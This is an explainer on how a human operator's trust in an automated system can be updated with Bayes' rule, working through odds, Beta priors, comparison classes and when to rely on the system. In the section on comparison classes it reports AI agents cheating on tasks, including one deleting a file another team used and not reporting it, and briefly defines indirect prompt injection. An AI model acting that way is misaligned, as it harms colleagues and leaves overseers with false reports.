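# Bayesian updating of a human operator's trust in an automated system

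## Trust in an automated system and Bayes' rule

Automation is technology that does work a person would otherwise do, such as selecting data, making decisions or controlling a process. A human operator usually supervises the automated system and decides when to act on its output, based partly on how much they trust it. The operator starts with some expectation of the system, perhaps from training or its reputation, and comes to trust it more or less after seeing it get things right and wrong.

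Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that specifies how much a belief should change given new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject was published in the 1760s, after his death. If an operator can express trust in an automated system as a probability, the rule determines how much that probability should change after each success or failure the operator observes.

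For example, when sensors raise an alarm, an AI system may judge whether it is real or false, and the operator either accepts the verdict or investigates. The operator sometimes learns afterwards whether the verdict was right. In intensive care, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, less than 23% of alarms require intervention, and staff who hear too many of the others respond more slowly or stop responding. Computer security teams have a similar problem, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys AI tools that filter and sort security alerts for human analysts. Operators with this many alarms want a system to judge them but have little time to check its verdicts.

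### Trust belief, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Saying that the operator "trusts" the alarm system could mean several things. The operator's trust belief is their degree of belief, between 0 and 100%, that the system will perform correctly on the next case, which here means giving the right verdict. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs. A system that gives the right verdict on 95% of alarms is 95% trustworthy even if the operator thinks it is useless. Reliance is the act of accepting a verdict.

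Calibration is the match between the operator's trust belief and the system's trustworthiness. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do and distrust as trust that falls short of it, and they give examples of harm from both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of their potential benefit.

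People's reliance on a system can differ greatly from their beliefs about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation they answered again and learned the correct answer. For 37 of the students, the model argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth it disagreed with the student again, and 61% of these students adopted its answer. Yet in a survey at the end, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, and how often it had said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7.

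The adviser had been thoroughly untrustworthy, and the students' low opinion of it was fairly well calibrated, yet most of them relied on it anyway. The study's design explains some of this reliance. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question on which the student had felt very unsure, and they estimated that about 40% of answers would have switched by chance. The adviser was also right about half the time in that last round, though the students could not have known it. Still, when there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is useful because one can pick the other answer. Students who acted on the record they had just seen would therefore have kept their original answers.

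Operators' use of a system does not always match their trust in it, so inferring either from the other will sometimes be badly wrong. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point to people who do not trust a system much but have to rely on it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite much research in which people report trusting an AI system and then do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high.

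An operator whose trust is perfectly calibrated can still accept wrong verdicts. If the alarm system is right 90% of the time, and the operator's trust belief is exactly 90%, an operator who accepts every verdict will be wrong one time in ten. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. To do that, the operator needs a way to tell which verdicts are correct, and the system's overall accuracy does not provide one.

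### Trust as an attitude and trust as a belief

Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or an automated system. Everett and colleagues count this among the definitions that researchers on trust in AI cite most often. Lee and See chose the word "attitude" to fit a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Under this scheme, an operator's beliefs about the alarm system's accuracy would shape trust but not be part of it, and trust would affect reliance through the operator's intention to rely on the system.

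Bayes' rule works on probabilities, and an attitude that is partly a feeling has no obvious probability attached to it, so the Bayesian account treats trust as a degree of belief. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, similarly define one agent's trust in another as its belief about the other's trustworthiness, and call the trust appropriate when that belief is correct. The following sections use "trust" in this narrower sense, up to the section on whether trust is a degree of belief, which covers the arguments that it is something more.

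### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a hypothesis with a probability of 90% has odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. In words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal its odds before, multiplied by how much better the hypothesis predicts that evidence than its negation does:

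posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the observation is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the belief should not change.

Suppose the operator thinks the alarm system is either sound, with a wrong verdict in 5% of cases, or faulty, with a wrong verdict in 40%. The operator is 90% sure that it is sound, but then investigates an alarm and finds that the system's verdict was wrong.

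- The prior odds that the system is sound are 9 to 1.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 1/8, because an error is eight times as probable from a faulty system as from a sound one.
- The posterior odds are 9 × 1/8, or 9 to 8.
- As a probability, that is 9 ÷ (9 + 8), or about 53%.

One error has lowered the operator's probability that the system is sound from 90% to about 53%. Many people find the size of this drop surprising, but counting cases makes it easier to understand. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems are sound and 100 are faulty, and each gives one verdict. About 45 of the sound systems will make an error (5% of 900), as will about 40 of the faulty ones (40% of 100). An operator who has just seen an error therefore has one of these 85 systems, of which 45 are sound.

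The 53% is the operator's belief that the system is sound. The trust belief is the probability that the next verdict will be correct, averaged over the sound and faulty conditions. Before the error, the operator's prior trust was 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60%, or 91.5%. After the error, the same calculation with the updated probabilities gives a posterior trust of about 78.5%. Trust falls much less than belief in the system's soundness because even a faulty system gets 60% of verdicts right.

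The example is simplified by assuming that the operator knows both error rates, is certain that the verdict was wrong, and considers only two conditions. A real system could have any error rate, which the next section handles with the Beta distribution. Bayes' rule also does not determine the initial 90%. A more sceptical operator who started with even odds would end with odds of 1 to 8, or about 11%, after the same error.

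### How operators ought to update, and how they do

The calculation above shows how much an operator should trust the system, given their prior belief and what they have now seen. People often confuse this normative question with the descriptive question of how much the operator actually comes to trust it. Finding out whether a real operator's trust would be anywhere near 53% requires an experiment.

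A collapse in trust after a single failure may be an overreaction, but nobody can tell without working out how large the drop should have been. In the example, trust in the next verdict should have fallen by about 13 percentage points. Poorly calibrated trust also doesn't prove that the operator reasoned badly. Suppose the alarm system was sound, with a trustworthiness of 95%. The error then moved the operator's trust from 91.5% to 78.5%, further from the true value. Lowering it was still not a mistake, because sound systems sometimes err and the operator couldn't have known that this was one of those times.

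In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared 240 people's beliefs about the accuracy of a simulated AI assistant with what Bayes' rule required, over 7,200 trials. The beliefs moved in the right direction but only roughly half as far as they should have, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. An operator who updated by half the required amount after the alarm system's error would stop at about 71%.

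People may update this way, but there is an influential kind of argument that it is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this Dutch Book argument, which David Lewis and Paul Teller extended to the updating of beliefs. According to the argument, a person who plans to update in any way other than by Bayes' rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the operator plans to stop at 71% after a wrong verdict. Before the next verdict, a bookmaker offers the operator $53 for a ticket that pays its holder $100 if the system is sound, with the sale void unless the verdict is wrong. That price is fair by the operator's present beliefs, so the operator sells. If the verdict is wrong, the operator, now 71% sure that the system is sound, will pay $71 to buy the ticket back, losing $18. To make the operator lose if the verdict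 is right too, the bookmaker also sells the operator a ticket that pays $10 if the verdict is wrong. The operator's present probability of an error is 8.5% (the 85 systems in 1,000), so 85 cents is a fair price. With both bets, the operator loses 85 cents if the verdict is right and about $9 if it is wrong.

Not everyone accepts the betting argument for Bayes' rule. A person who hates gambling may be very confident of something and still refuse to bet on it, and some philosophers think that losing money is the wrong sort of reason for a rule about belief. Some of them defend the same rule by appealing to the accuracy of beliefs instead. Most Bayesians accept the rule for one reason or another, and researchers on trust use it as a benchmark without settling which reason is right.

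Comparing operators with that benchmark requires repeated measurements, because Bayes' rule describes changes in belief, and for a long time few studies had them. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) point out in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that most earlier research measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two operators can give the same final score even if one has been gaining trust and the other losing it. An early exception was a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked properly and dropped sharply when the researchers made it fail on trials 26 and 40. Yang and colleagues had 75 people rate their trust in a decision aid after each of 40 trials, and by the time of *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type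 Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) there was a growing body of work on how trust develops from moment to moment. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data from Biswas and colleagues, pairs the belief a person held going into each trial with the belief they reported after feedback on it, so that each update can be compared with the one Bayes' rule requires.

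## From prior trust to posterior trust

The alarm system in the earlier example had only two possible error rates, but a real one could be right 62% of the time, 97%, or anything in between. The operator's prior trust has to cover all these possibilities, so a single percentage does not describe it fully.

### The level and strength of prior trust

Suppose three operators each think there is an 80% chance that the alarm system's next verdict will be right. One is guessing from a sales brochure, another has watched a demonstration, and the third has read the results of a long trial at a similar site. If the system then gets a verdict wrong, the operator with the brochure has good reason to lower that estimate. The operator who read the trial results has less reason to, because a system that is right 80% of the time is still wrong one time in five.

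All three operators have a prior trust of 80%, but their prior strengths differ. Prior strength is the number of imagined past cases that a belief is equivalent to. If the brochure counts as one case, the demonstration as ten and the trial as 100, a single error should lower the operators' trust to 40%, about 73% and about 79% respectively. Someone who knew only that all three had started at 80% could not have predicted these changes or judged whether any operator had overreacted.

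An operator's prior strength, the number of cases their prior trust is worth, can be calculated from how they would respond to an error, though people rarely think of their beliefs this way. If an operator thinks one error should lower their trust from 80% to 75%, their prior strength is 15, which is the 75% they would end with divided by the 5 percentage points they would lose. An operator who would go down only to 79% has a prior strength of 79.

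### The Beta distribution

Statisticians usually describe a belief about an unknown success rate with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over all the possible rates from 0 to 100%, and it is higher where the rate is more likely to be. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape. If θ stands for the alarm system's accuracy, the height of the Beta(a, b) curve at θ is proportional to:

θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

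The level of trust is the mean of the curve, a ÷ (a + b), and the strength of trust is a + b. Beta(8, 2) has a level of 80% and a strength of 10, as though the operator had already seen eight right verdicts and two wrong ones. Beta(80, 20) has the same level but a strength of 100.

The stronger belief has a much narrower curve. A curve's standard deviation, which measures how far the possible accuracies typically lie from the mean, is the square root of level × (1 − level) ÷ (strength + 1). It is about 12 percentage points for Beta(8, 2) and 4 for Beta(80, 20).

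Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Trust Mechanism with Attack Detection for IoT*, use Beta distributions to let networked devices such as sensors decide which other devices to trust. They define one device's trust in another as its estimate of the probability of satisfactory service in their next interaction, which is very close to an operator's trust belief. For a device that knows almost nothing about another, they consider Beta(1, 1) a reasonable prior. Its curve is flat, so every success rate is equally likely. But even a flat prior expresses an opinion, because its level is 50%, and an operator who adopted it would expect a new alarm system to be right only half the time.

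### Adding the new evidence

Suppose the operator checks some verdicts and finds that r were right and w were wrong. If the system's accuracy is θ, each right verdict had probability θ and each wrong one had probability 1 − θ. Provided the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole series is θ^r × (1 − θ)^w. Under Bayes' rule, the operator multiplies the height of the prior curve at each θ by this probability:

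θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1) × θ^r × (1 − θ)^w = θ^(a + r − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b + w − 1)

The result has the same form as the prior, so the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + w). The operator only has to add the number of right verdicts to a and the number of wrong verdicts to b.

Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial model, because the number of right verdicts in a fixed number of independent tries follows a binomial distribution. The binomial formula also has a factor for the number of orders in which the right and wrong verdicts could have occurred. Dogucu, in *The Beta-Binomial Model*, starts with that factor and then drops it, which is safe because it is the same for every θ and so does not affect the shape of the curve.

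If the operator has checked n verdicts in total, posterior trust is (a + r) ÷ (a + b + n). Rearranging this gives a weighted average:

posterior trust = strength ÷ (strength + n) × prior level + n ÷ (strength + n) × observed success rate

A tutorial on R-universe, a site that hosts statistical software, calls a + b the "prior sample size" because it enters the formula in the same way as the actual sample size n. *Posterior mean* (2026) derives similar weighted averages for two other standard models. In one of them, which describes events that happen at some rate over time, the weights are amounts of time. For example, an operator who cared about breakdowns per month would express the strength of their prior in months of imagined observation.

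Now suppose the three operators with 80% trust check the same ten verdicts and find that six were right and four were wrong.

| Prior | Prior strength | Weight on prior level | Posterior | Posterior trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 1/11 | Beta(6.8, 4.2) | 62% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 10 | 1/2 | Beta(14, 6) | 70% |
| Beta(80, 20) | 100 | 10/11 | Beta(86, 24) | 78% |

For the operator who began with Beta(8, 2), the ten real cases count as much as the ten imagined ones, so posterior trust is 70%, halfway between the prior 80% and the observed 60%. This operator should still be quite unsure about the system, because under Beta(14, 6) there is a 95% chance that its accuracy is between about 49% and 87%.

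An operator with the weakest prior in the table, Beta(0.8, 0.2), thinks the system is probably either excellent or terrible, because the curve rises steeply at both ends when a and b are both below 1. They give a 37% chance to an accuracy above 99%. One error rules out perfect accuracy and makes near-perfect accuracy very unlikely, so their trust falls to 40%.

With enough evidence, these differences mostly disappear. If the operators had checked 1,000 verdicts and found 600 right, all three would have posterior trust between 60% and 62%. People who start at different levels also converge. The textbook *Bayes Rules!*, in its chapter *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, gives the example of analysts estimating what share of films pass the Bechdel test, a test of how films portray women. An optimistic analyst starts with Beta(14, 1), a level of 93%, and an analyst with no idea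 starts with Beta(1, 1). If six films out of ten passed, the optimist would be at 80% and the other analyst at 58%. If 600 out of 1,000 passed, both would be within one percentage point of 60%.

### Why errors move trust more than successes

The Beta-binomial model counts each success and each failure as one case, but a failure changes trust more when the operator already expects the system to be right. Starting from Beta(8, 2), one right verdict raises trust from 80% to about 82%, while one wrong verdict lowers it to about 73%, a change four times as large. If trust started at 95%, an error would have 19 times the effect of a success. An operator who reacts much more to errors than to successes may therefore be following Bayes' rule exactly, although some models fitted to real operators also give successes and failures unequal weights.

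Each new case also carries less weight than the one before. An error lowers the trust of an operator with Beta(8, 2) by seven percentage points, but by only about three once that operator has reached Beta(14, 6).

The order of the verdicts does not affect the result in this model. Six right verdicts followed by four wrong ones lead to the same 70% as the same verdicts in a random order. In the first case, many operators would suspect that something had just broken, and they could well be right. The model cannot represent that suspicion because it assumes that the system's accuracy never changes. This was a problem for Zhou and colleagues, whose devices can go wrong or start to misbehave, so they gave recent interactions more weight than old ones.

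### Where prior trust comes from

The level and strength of an operator's prior trust must come from something other than verdicts the operator has checked. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes three sources of variation in trust that Hoff and Bashir distinguished in an earlier review. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the person's mood and workload. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system.

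If operators know nothing about a system, their starting trust depends only on their disposition. This amounts to a belief about machines in general, and it should usually be weak because machines vary so much. People differ in disposition, and researchers have measured how much it affects their starting trust. But Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, call the research on which groups of people are more trusting very limited.

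Circumstances should affect the trust belief only when they are evidence about how the system will perform. Heavy rain may make the alarm sensors less reliable, so an operator should trust the system's verdicts less when it is raining heavily. An operator's tiredness doesn't affect the system's accuracy, so it shouldn't change the trust belief. It can still be a good reason to rely on the system more, since tired people make more mistakes. Hobbs and colleagues note that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it.

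According to Hobbs and colleagues, a good reputation tends to raise people's initial trust in a system, while expertise in the automated task may lower it. The experts' caution could be reasonable if they know about difficult cases that people impressed by the system have never encountered. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, also include experience from before the current interaction in learned trust, so an operator may already have considerable learned trust before the system makes its first recommendation.

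Hobbs and colleagues also report that people tend to start by assuming automation is perfect and then lose trust quickly after any error. A high but weak prior would produce the same pattern without any overreaction. If prior trust has a level of 99% and a strength of 2, one error should lower it to 66%. With a strength of 100, one error should lower it only to 98%. In the first case, the operator updated correctly but was wrong to start at 99% on so little evidence. An operator who was certain that the system was perfect could not use Bayes' rule after an error, because they had given that error a probability of zero.

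Training and published test records can provide much stronger priors. If a system correctly judged 450 of 500 test alarms, an operator could in principle start with Beta(450, 50). That would treat a test alarm as being as informative as one at the operator's own site, which is seldom true. One remedy is to count each test case as a fraction of a real one. If each counts as a tenth, the record becomes Beta(45, 5), which keeps the level at 90% but lowers the strength from 500 to 50. Statisticians call this a power prior because it raises the probability of the test results to a power below 1.

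The size of the fraction is a matter of judgement, and so is whether to lower the level as well. If a vendor tested the system mostly on easy alarms, giving the record less weight will not make it accurate.

Some records can't supply counts of successes and failures. Wenskovitch and colleagues studied a tool that recommends what power grid operators should do to prepare for the loss of a piece of equipment. There is often more than one good way to do this, so the researchers scored operators' actions on how long they took, how much they changed the grid and how far the grid then exceeded its operating limits. To turn such scores into a Beta prior, someone has to decide what counts as a success.

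### Choosing a comparison class

If a system is too new to have a record, the operator can look at the records of similar systems. The difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, is deciding which systems are similar. Every system belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability of success can vary widely depending on which class the operator uses.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests launched in December 2026, provides a good example. One of its tests measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent assigned to free up shared storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using,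 and filed no report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

An alarm system built on such an agent might cheat by closing alarms without examining them. Suppose an operator receives one built on a new Google model that nobody has tested. If the comparison class is all of Google's models, the rates include both 8.0% and 62.8%. If it is the Gemini 4 models, the rates range from 8.0% to 19.5%. But if the new model is a Flash model, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, Gemini 3.8 Flash may be the most similar to it. These classes are all sensible, but they lead to very different expectations.

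The choice of class affects the strength of the prior as well as its level. When the members of a class differ a lot, knowing that a system belongs to it reveals little about that system. Solving the earlier formula for the standard deviation gives the strength that matches a given spread:

strength = level × (1 − level) ÷ (standard deviation)² − 1

An operator who considers all of Google's models might expect a cheating rate of about 35%, with a standard deviation of 27 points, which is a prior with a strength of about 2. Another who considers only Gemini 4 models might expect 14%, with a standard deviation of 5 points and a strength of about 47. If both then examine 20 of the system's runs carefully and find no cheating, the first operator's expected cheating rate should drop to about 3% and the second's to about 10%. The first operator began with a much worse opinion of the system but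 ends with a better one, because the weaker prior gives the 20 runs more weight.

The strength of 47 is probably too high, since it relies on a spread estimated from only a few models. Test results are also uncertain. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also points out that most AI safety data comes from developers, whereas Gray Swan funds its own public tests, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. An operator might reasonably give a vendor's own results less weight than Gray Swan's public tests.

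Bayes' rule doesn't determine which class to use. Operators can avoid choosing just one by learning from every system with a record, and more from those most like theirs. They then need a measure of how much one system's record should count towards trust in another. They need the same kind of measure when a single system takes on a new task.

### Carrying trust over from one task to another

Suppose the alarm system has been judging fire alarms, and the operator is about to let it judge intruder alarms as well. The operator initially expected 80% accuracy on both tasks, with a Beta(8, 2) prior for fire alarms. After the system judges ten out of ten fire alarms correctly, the operator's posterior for that task is Beta(18, 2), which raises their trust in it from 80% to 90%. How much should they now trust the system with intruder alarms?

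It depends on whether systems that are better than average at one task also tend to be better at the other. The correlation between the two accuracies measures this tendency, from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). If the relationship is roughly a straight line, the rule is:

change in trust on the new task = correlation × (spread on the new task ÷ spread on the old task) × change in trust on the old task

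The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy among systems of this kind. If it is the same for both tasks and the correlation is 0.3, the ten-point rise on fire alarms should raise prior trust on intruder alarms by three points, to 83%. The other seven points do not carry over because much of what makes a system good at detecting fires, such as a well-placed smoke sensor, does not help it detect intruders. If the spread were twice as large for intruder alarms as for fire alarms, the same correlation would justify a six-point rise.

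If the system's accuracy on fire alarms and its accuracy on intruder alarms have a correlation of 0.3, the operator should remain almost as uncertain about intruder alarms as before. Even knowing the accuracy on fire alarms exactly would remove only 9% of the variance in the accuracy on intruder alarms (the square of the correlation). At a correlation of 0.9, it would remove 81%. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if designers improve performance on one task at the expense of the other. Good results on fire alarms would then be a reason to trust the system less with intruders.

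Operators could estimate the correlation if they had records of many systems on both tasks, but they usually have to guess. It may be safe to assume that a person who is careful at one job will be careful at a similar one, but Gray Swan's results are a reason not to assume the same of AI models. Faisal reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the ranking flipped on another Gray Swan test, where Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. That test measured how well models resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

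Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, built a Bayesian model of trust that covers many tasks. They model trust as a function that assigns each task a probability of success, rather than as a single number. They represent the operator's uncertainty about this function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process includes a measure of similarity between tasks, which is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. When a robot succeeds at picking up a bottle, the model greatly raises trust that it can pick up a can but barely raises trust that it can cross a room.

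The model also has an equivalent of prior strength. In one version, Soh and colleagues started it with a few imaginary successes and failures to represent the experience that people bring with them. These work like the imagined cases behind Beta(8, 2), except that each belongs to a particular kind of task.

The researchers measured task similarity using verbal descriptions of the tasks and fitted the measure to the trust that participants reported. In their experiments, people carried more trust over between tasks they saw as similar. But the fitted measure captures how alike the tasks seem to people. Carry-over is rational only if it matches how closely the robot's actual success rates on the tasks are correlated, which might be quite different.

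Carry-over can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be one of three types: one that fails at both an easy task and a hard one, one that can do only the easy task, and one that can do both. The operator's prior trust is then 67% for the easy task and 33% for the hard one.

- If the robot succeeds at the hard task, it must be able to do both, so trust on the easy task rises from 67% to 100%.
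- If it succeeds at the easy task, two types remain possible, and trust on the hard task rises only from 33% to 50%.
- If it fails at the easy task, trust on the hard task falls from 33% to zero.
- If it fails at the hard task, trust on the easy task falls only from 67% to 50%.

Success at a hard task is strong evidence that the system can do easier ones, and failure at an easy task is strong evidence that it will fail at harder ones. A Gaussian process with only a symmetric measure of similarity between tasks has trouble reproducing this asymmetry, so Soh and colleagues gave the model prior expectations about how difficult each task would be, or used imaginary cases to the same effect.

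An operator can treat a new version of a system much like a new task. Suppose the operator has reached Beta(14, 6) when the vendor installs an update. If the update is as likely to have improved the system as worsened it, the operator could keep the trust level at 70% but halve both counts, giving Beta(7, 3). The old record still counts, but new verdicts change trust about twice as fast. Halving might not be enough for a major update. For example, Faisal gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

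### When to rely on the system

After updating their trust, operators must decide whether to rely on the system. In the simplest case, all mistakes are equally bad, whoever makes them, and judging an alarm oneself takes no extra effort. An operator who accepts the system's verdict is then wrong with probability 1 minus their posterior trust, while one who decides alone is wrong with probability 1 minus their own expected accuracy. The operator should therefore rely on the system whenever posterior trust is higher than their own expected accuracy.

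Suppose all three operators from the table expect to be right about 75% of alarms on their own. After six right verdicts and four wrong ones, the operators with posterior trust of 62% and 70% should judge the next alarm themselves, and the one with 78% should accept the system's verdict. All three started with 80% trust and saw the same ten verdicts, so the difference comes from the strength of their priors.

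Prior strength has no further effect on the decision about the next alarm. Trust of 78% justifies accepting the system's verdict whether that trust carries the weight of 100 cases or one. Prior strength does affect whether to keep checking, because a few more errors could easily bring weakly held trust below 75%, while strongly held trust would take longer to change.

Operators can estimate their own accuracy with the same method. Someone who starts with a flat prior and finds that they judged 15 of 20 alarms correctly should expect to be right about 73% of the time. Comparing this figure with the system's estimated accuracy is reliable only if both estimates are sound, and an overconfident operator may reject a system that is more accurate than they are.

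Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee that resembles this rule but covers what operators actually do. In that model, a person's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their confidence in their own manual control. Both change gradually as the person sees what they and the automation can do, so a preference can persist for a while after those abilities have changed.

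With alarms, the two possible errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose missing a real fire is 100 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, and the system has just classified an alarm as false. Even if the operator is 98% sure that the classification is right, accepting it carries a 2% chance of missing a fire, an expected harm equal to that of two unnecessary investigations. Checking leads to at most one unnecessary investigation, so the operator should check.

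## How strongly an observation should change trust

Besides checking a system's verdicts, operators can learn about it from whether its verdicts match their own judgments, its reported confidence, its explanations and their colleagues' opinions of it. Each of these observations has its own likelihood ratio, which determines how much that observation should change trust.

An observation should not change trust more because it is memorable. In the earlier example, a sound alarm system gave a wrong verdict in 5% of cases and a faulty one in 40%. Suppose the system makes an error that sends fire engines and a television crew to an empty warehouse. If one in 50 errors is this bad for both kinds of system, the probability of such an error is 0.05 × 0.02 for a sound system and 0.40 × 0.02 for a faulty one, and the ratio is still 1/8. The consequences of such errors may be a good reason to rely on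 the system less, but the operator's trust should fall no further than it would after an error that sent one guard down a corridor.

A mundane error can justify a much larger loss of trust than a striking one. If sound systems mistake a scheduled fire drill for a real fire once in 1,000 drills, and faulty systems do so once in 10, the likelihood ratio of sound to faulty is 1/100. After one such error, an operator who was 90% sure that the system was sound should be only about 8% sure.

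Some things that impress people have a likelihood ratio close to 1. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) use the term "trustworthiness cues" for the features from which people judge a system's trustworthiness, and they stress that these cues may not match how trustworthy the system actually is. They cite a survey of how 2,500 people judge websites, in which people mentioned the look of the design most often. A vendor can give a faulty alarm system as attractive a screen as a reliable one, so the screen's appearance should not affect the operator's trust in the system's output.

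### Failures and successes

In the sound-or-faulty example, an error has a likelihood ratio of 1/8, while a right verdict has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. Right verdicts are weak evidence because a faulty system also gets most verdicts right. After one error, four right verdicts bring the operator's belief that the system is sound back to about 88%, and a fifth brings it to 92%. Offsetting one error therefore takes between four and five right verdicts.

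There is a more general reason why failures should often count for more than successes. Before seeing a verdict, an operator who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect their belief to rise or fall on average, because if they expected it to rise, they would already have reason to raise it. An operator who is 90% sure that the system is sound will go up by 3.4 percentage points after a right verdict and down by 37.1 after a wrong one. The probability they give to a right verdict is 91.5%, and to a wrong one 8.5%, so the likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out on average.

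The same balance explains why a failure moved the Beta(8, 2) operator's trust four times as far as a success did. At 80% trust, the operator considers a success four times as likely as a failure. For an operator who started at 20%, a success should move trust four times as far as a failure. Trust should move equally far in both directions only if the operator expected successes and failures to be equally likely.

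### Checked verdicts

Checked verdicts are usually the best evidence an operator can get, because whether a verdict was right depends directly on how well the system works. This kind of feedback made a large difference in experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which students took advice from language models. Across the experiments, students who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed consistently helpful models 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Students who never learned the correct answers could not tell the two kinds of model apart, and followed the helpful ones 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. The 61% reported earlier came from a question on which students had felt very unsure.

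A check is only as good as the operator's investigation. An operator may look into an alarm, decide that the system misjudged it, and be mistaken. If investigations reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, an apparent error can be a real one that the operator caught or a right verdict that the operator misjudged:

- For a sound system, the probability of an apparent error is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%.
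- For a faulty system, it is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1, or 42%.

The likelihood ratio is 1/3 instead of 1/8, so the operator's belief that the system is sound should fall from 90% to 75%, not to 53%. If the system is sound, most of the apparent errors would be the operator's own.

### Agreement with the operator's own judgement

Operators often never find out whether a verdict was right, but they can compare it with their own judgment. If the operator is right about 75% of alarms, and the operator and the system make their mistakes independently, a sound system will agree with the operator 72.5% of the time and a faulty one 55%, including cases in which both are wrong.

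Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, and disagreement about 0.6. A single disagreement should lower the operator's belief that the system is sound from 90% to about 85%. This is a much smaller drop than after a confirmed error, because the operator may well be the one who is wrong. More accurate operators can learn more from these comparisons. An operator who was right 99% of the time could treat a disagreement almost as a confirmed error, while one who was guessing would learn nothing from it. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did adapt to the quality of a human adviser without feedback, such as when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own.

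Agreement should raise the operator's trust less if the two judgements have a common source, such as images from the same camera with a dirty lens. An operator who sees the system's verdict first may also persuade themselves that it is right, and their agreement is then almost worthless as evidence about the system. Operators can avoid this influence by writing down their own judgement before looking at the verdict.

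Operators can also easily count an agreement twice. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that in 28.7% of responses in its experiments, people kept their original view and held it more strongly after an AI confirmed it. This can be reasonable, because a second opinion is evidence. But an operator who becomes surer of a judgement because the system agreed with it cannot then count that added certainty as further evidence that the system was right.

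### Stated confidence and explanations

Many systems display a confidence figure with each verdict. If the system is right 99% of the time when it displays 99%, and 60% when it displays 60%, the figure is very useful for deciding which verdicts to accept. But a faulty system can display 99% as easily as a sound one, so the display alone is not evidence that the figures are accurate.

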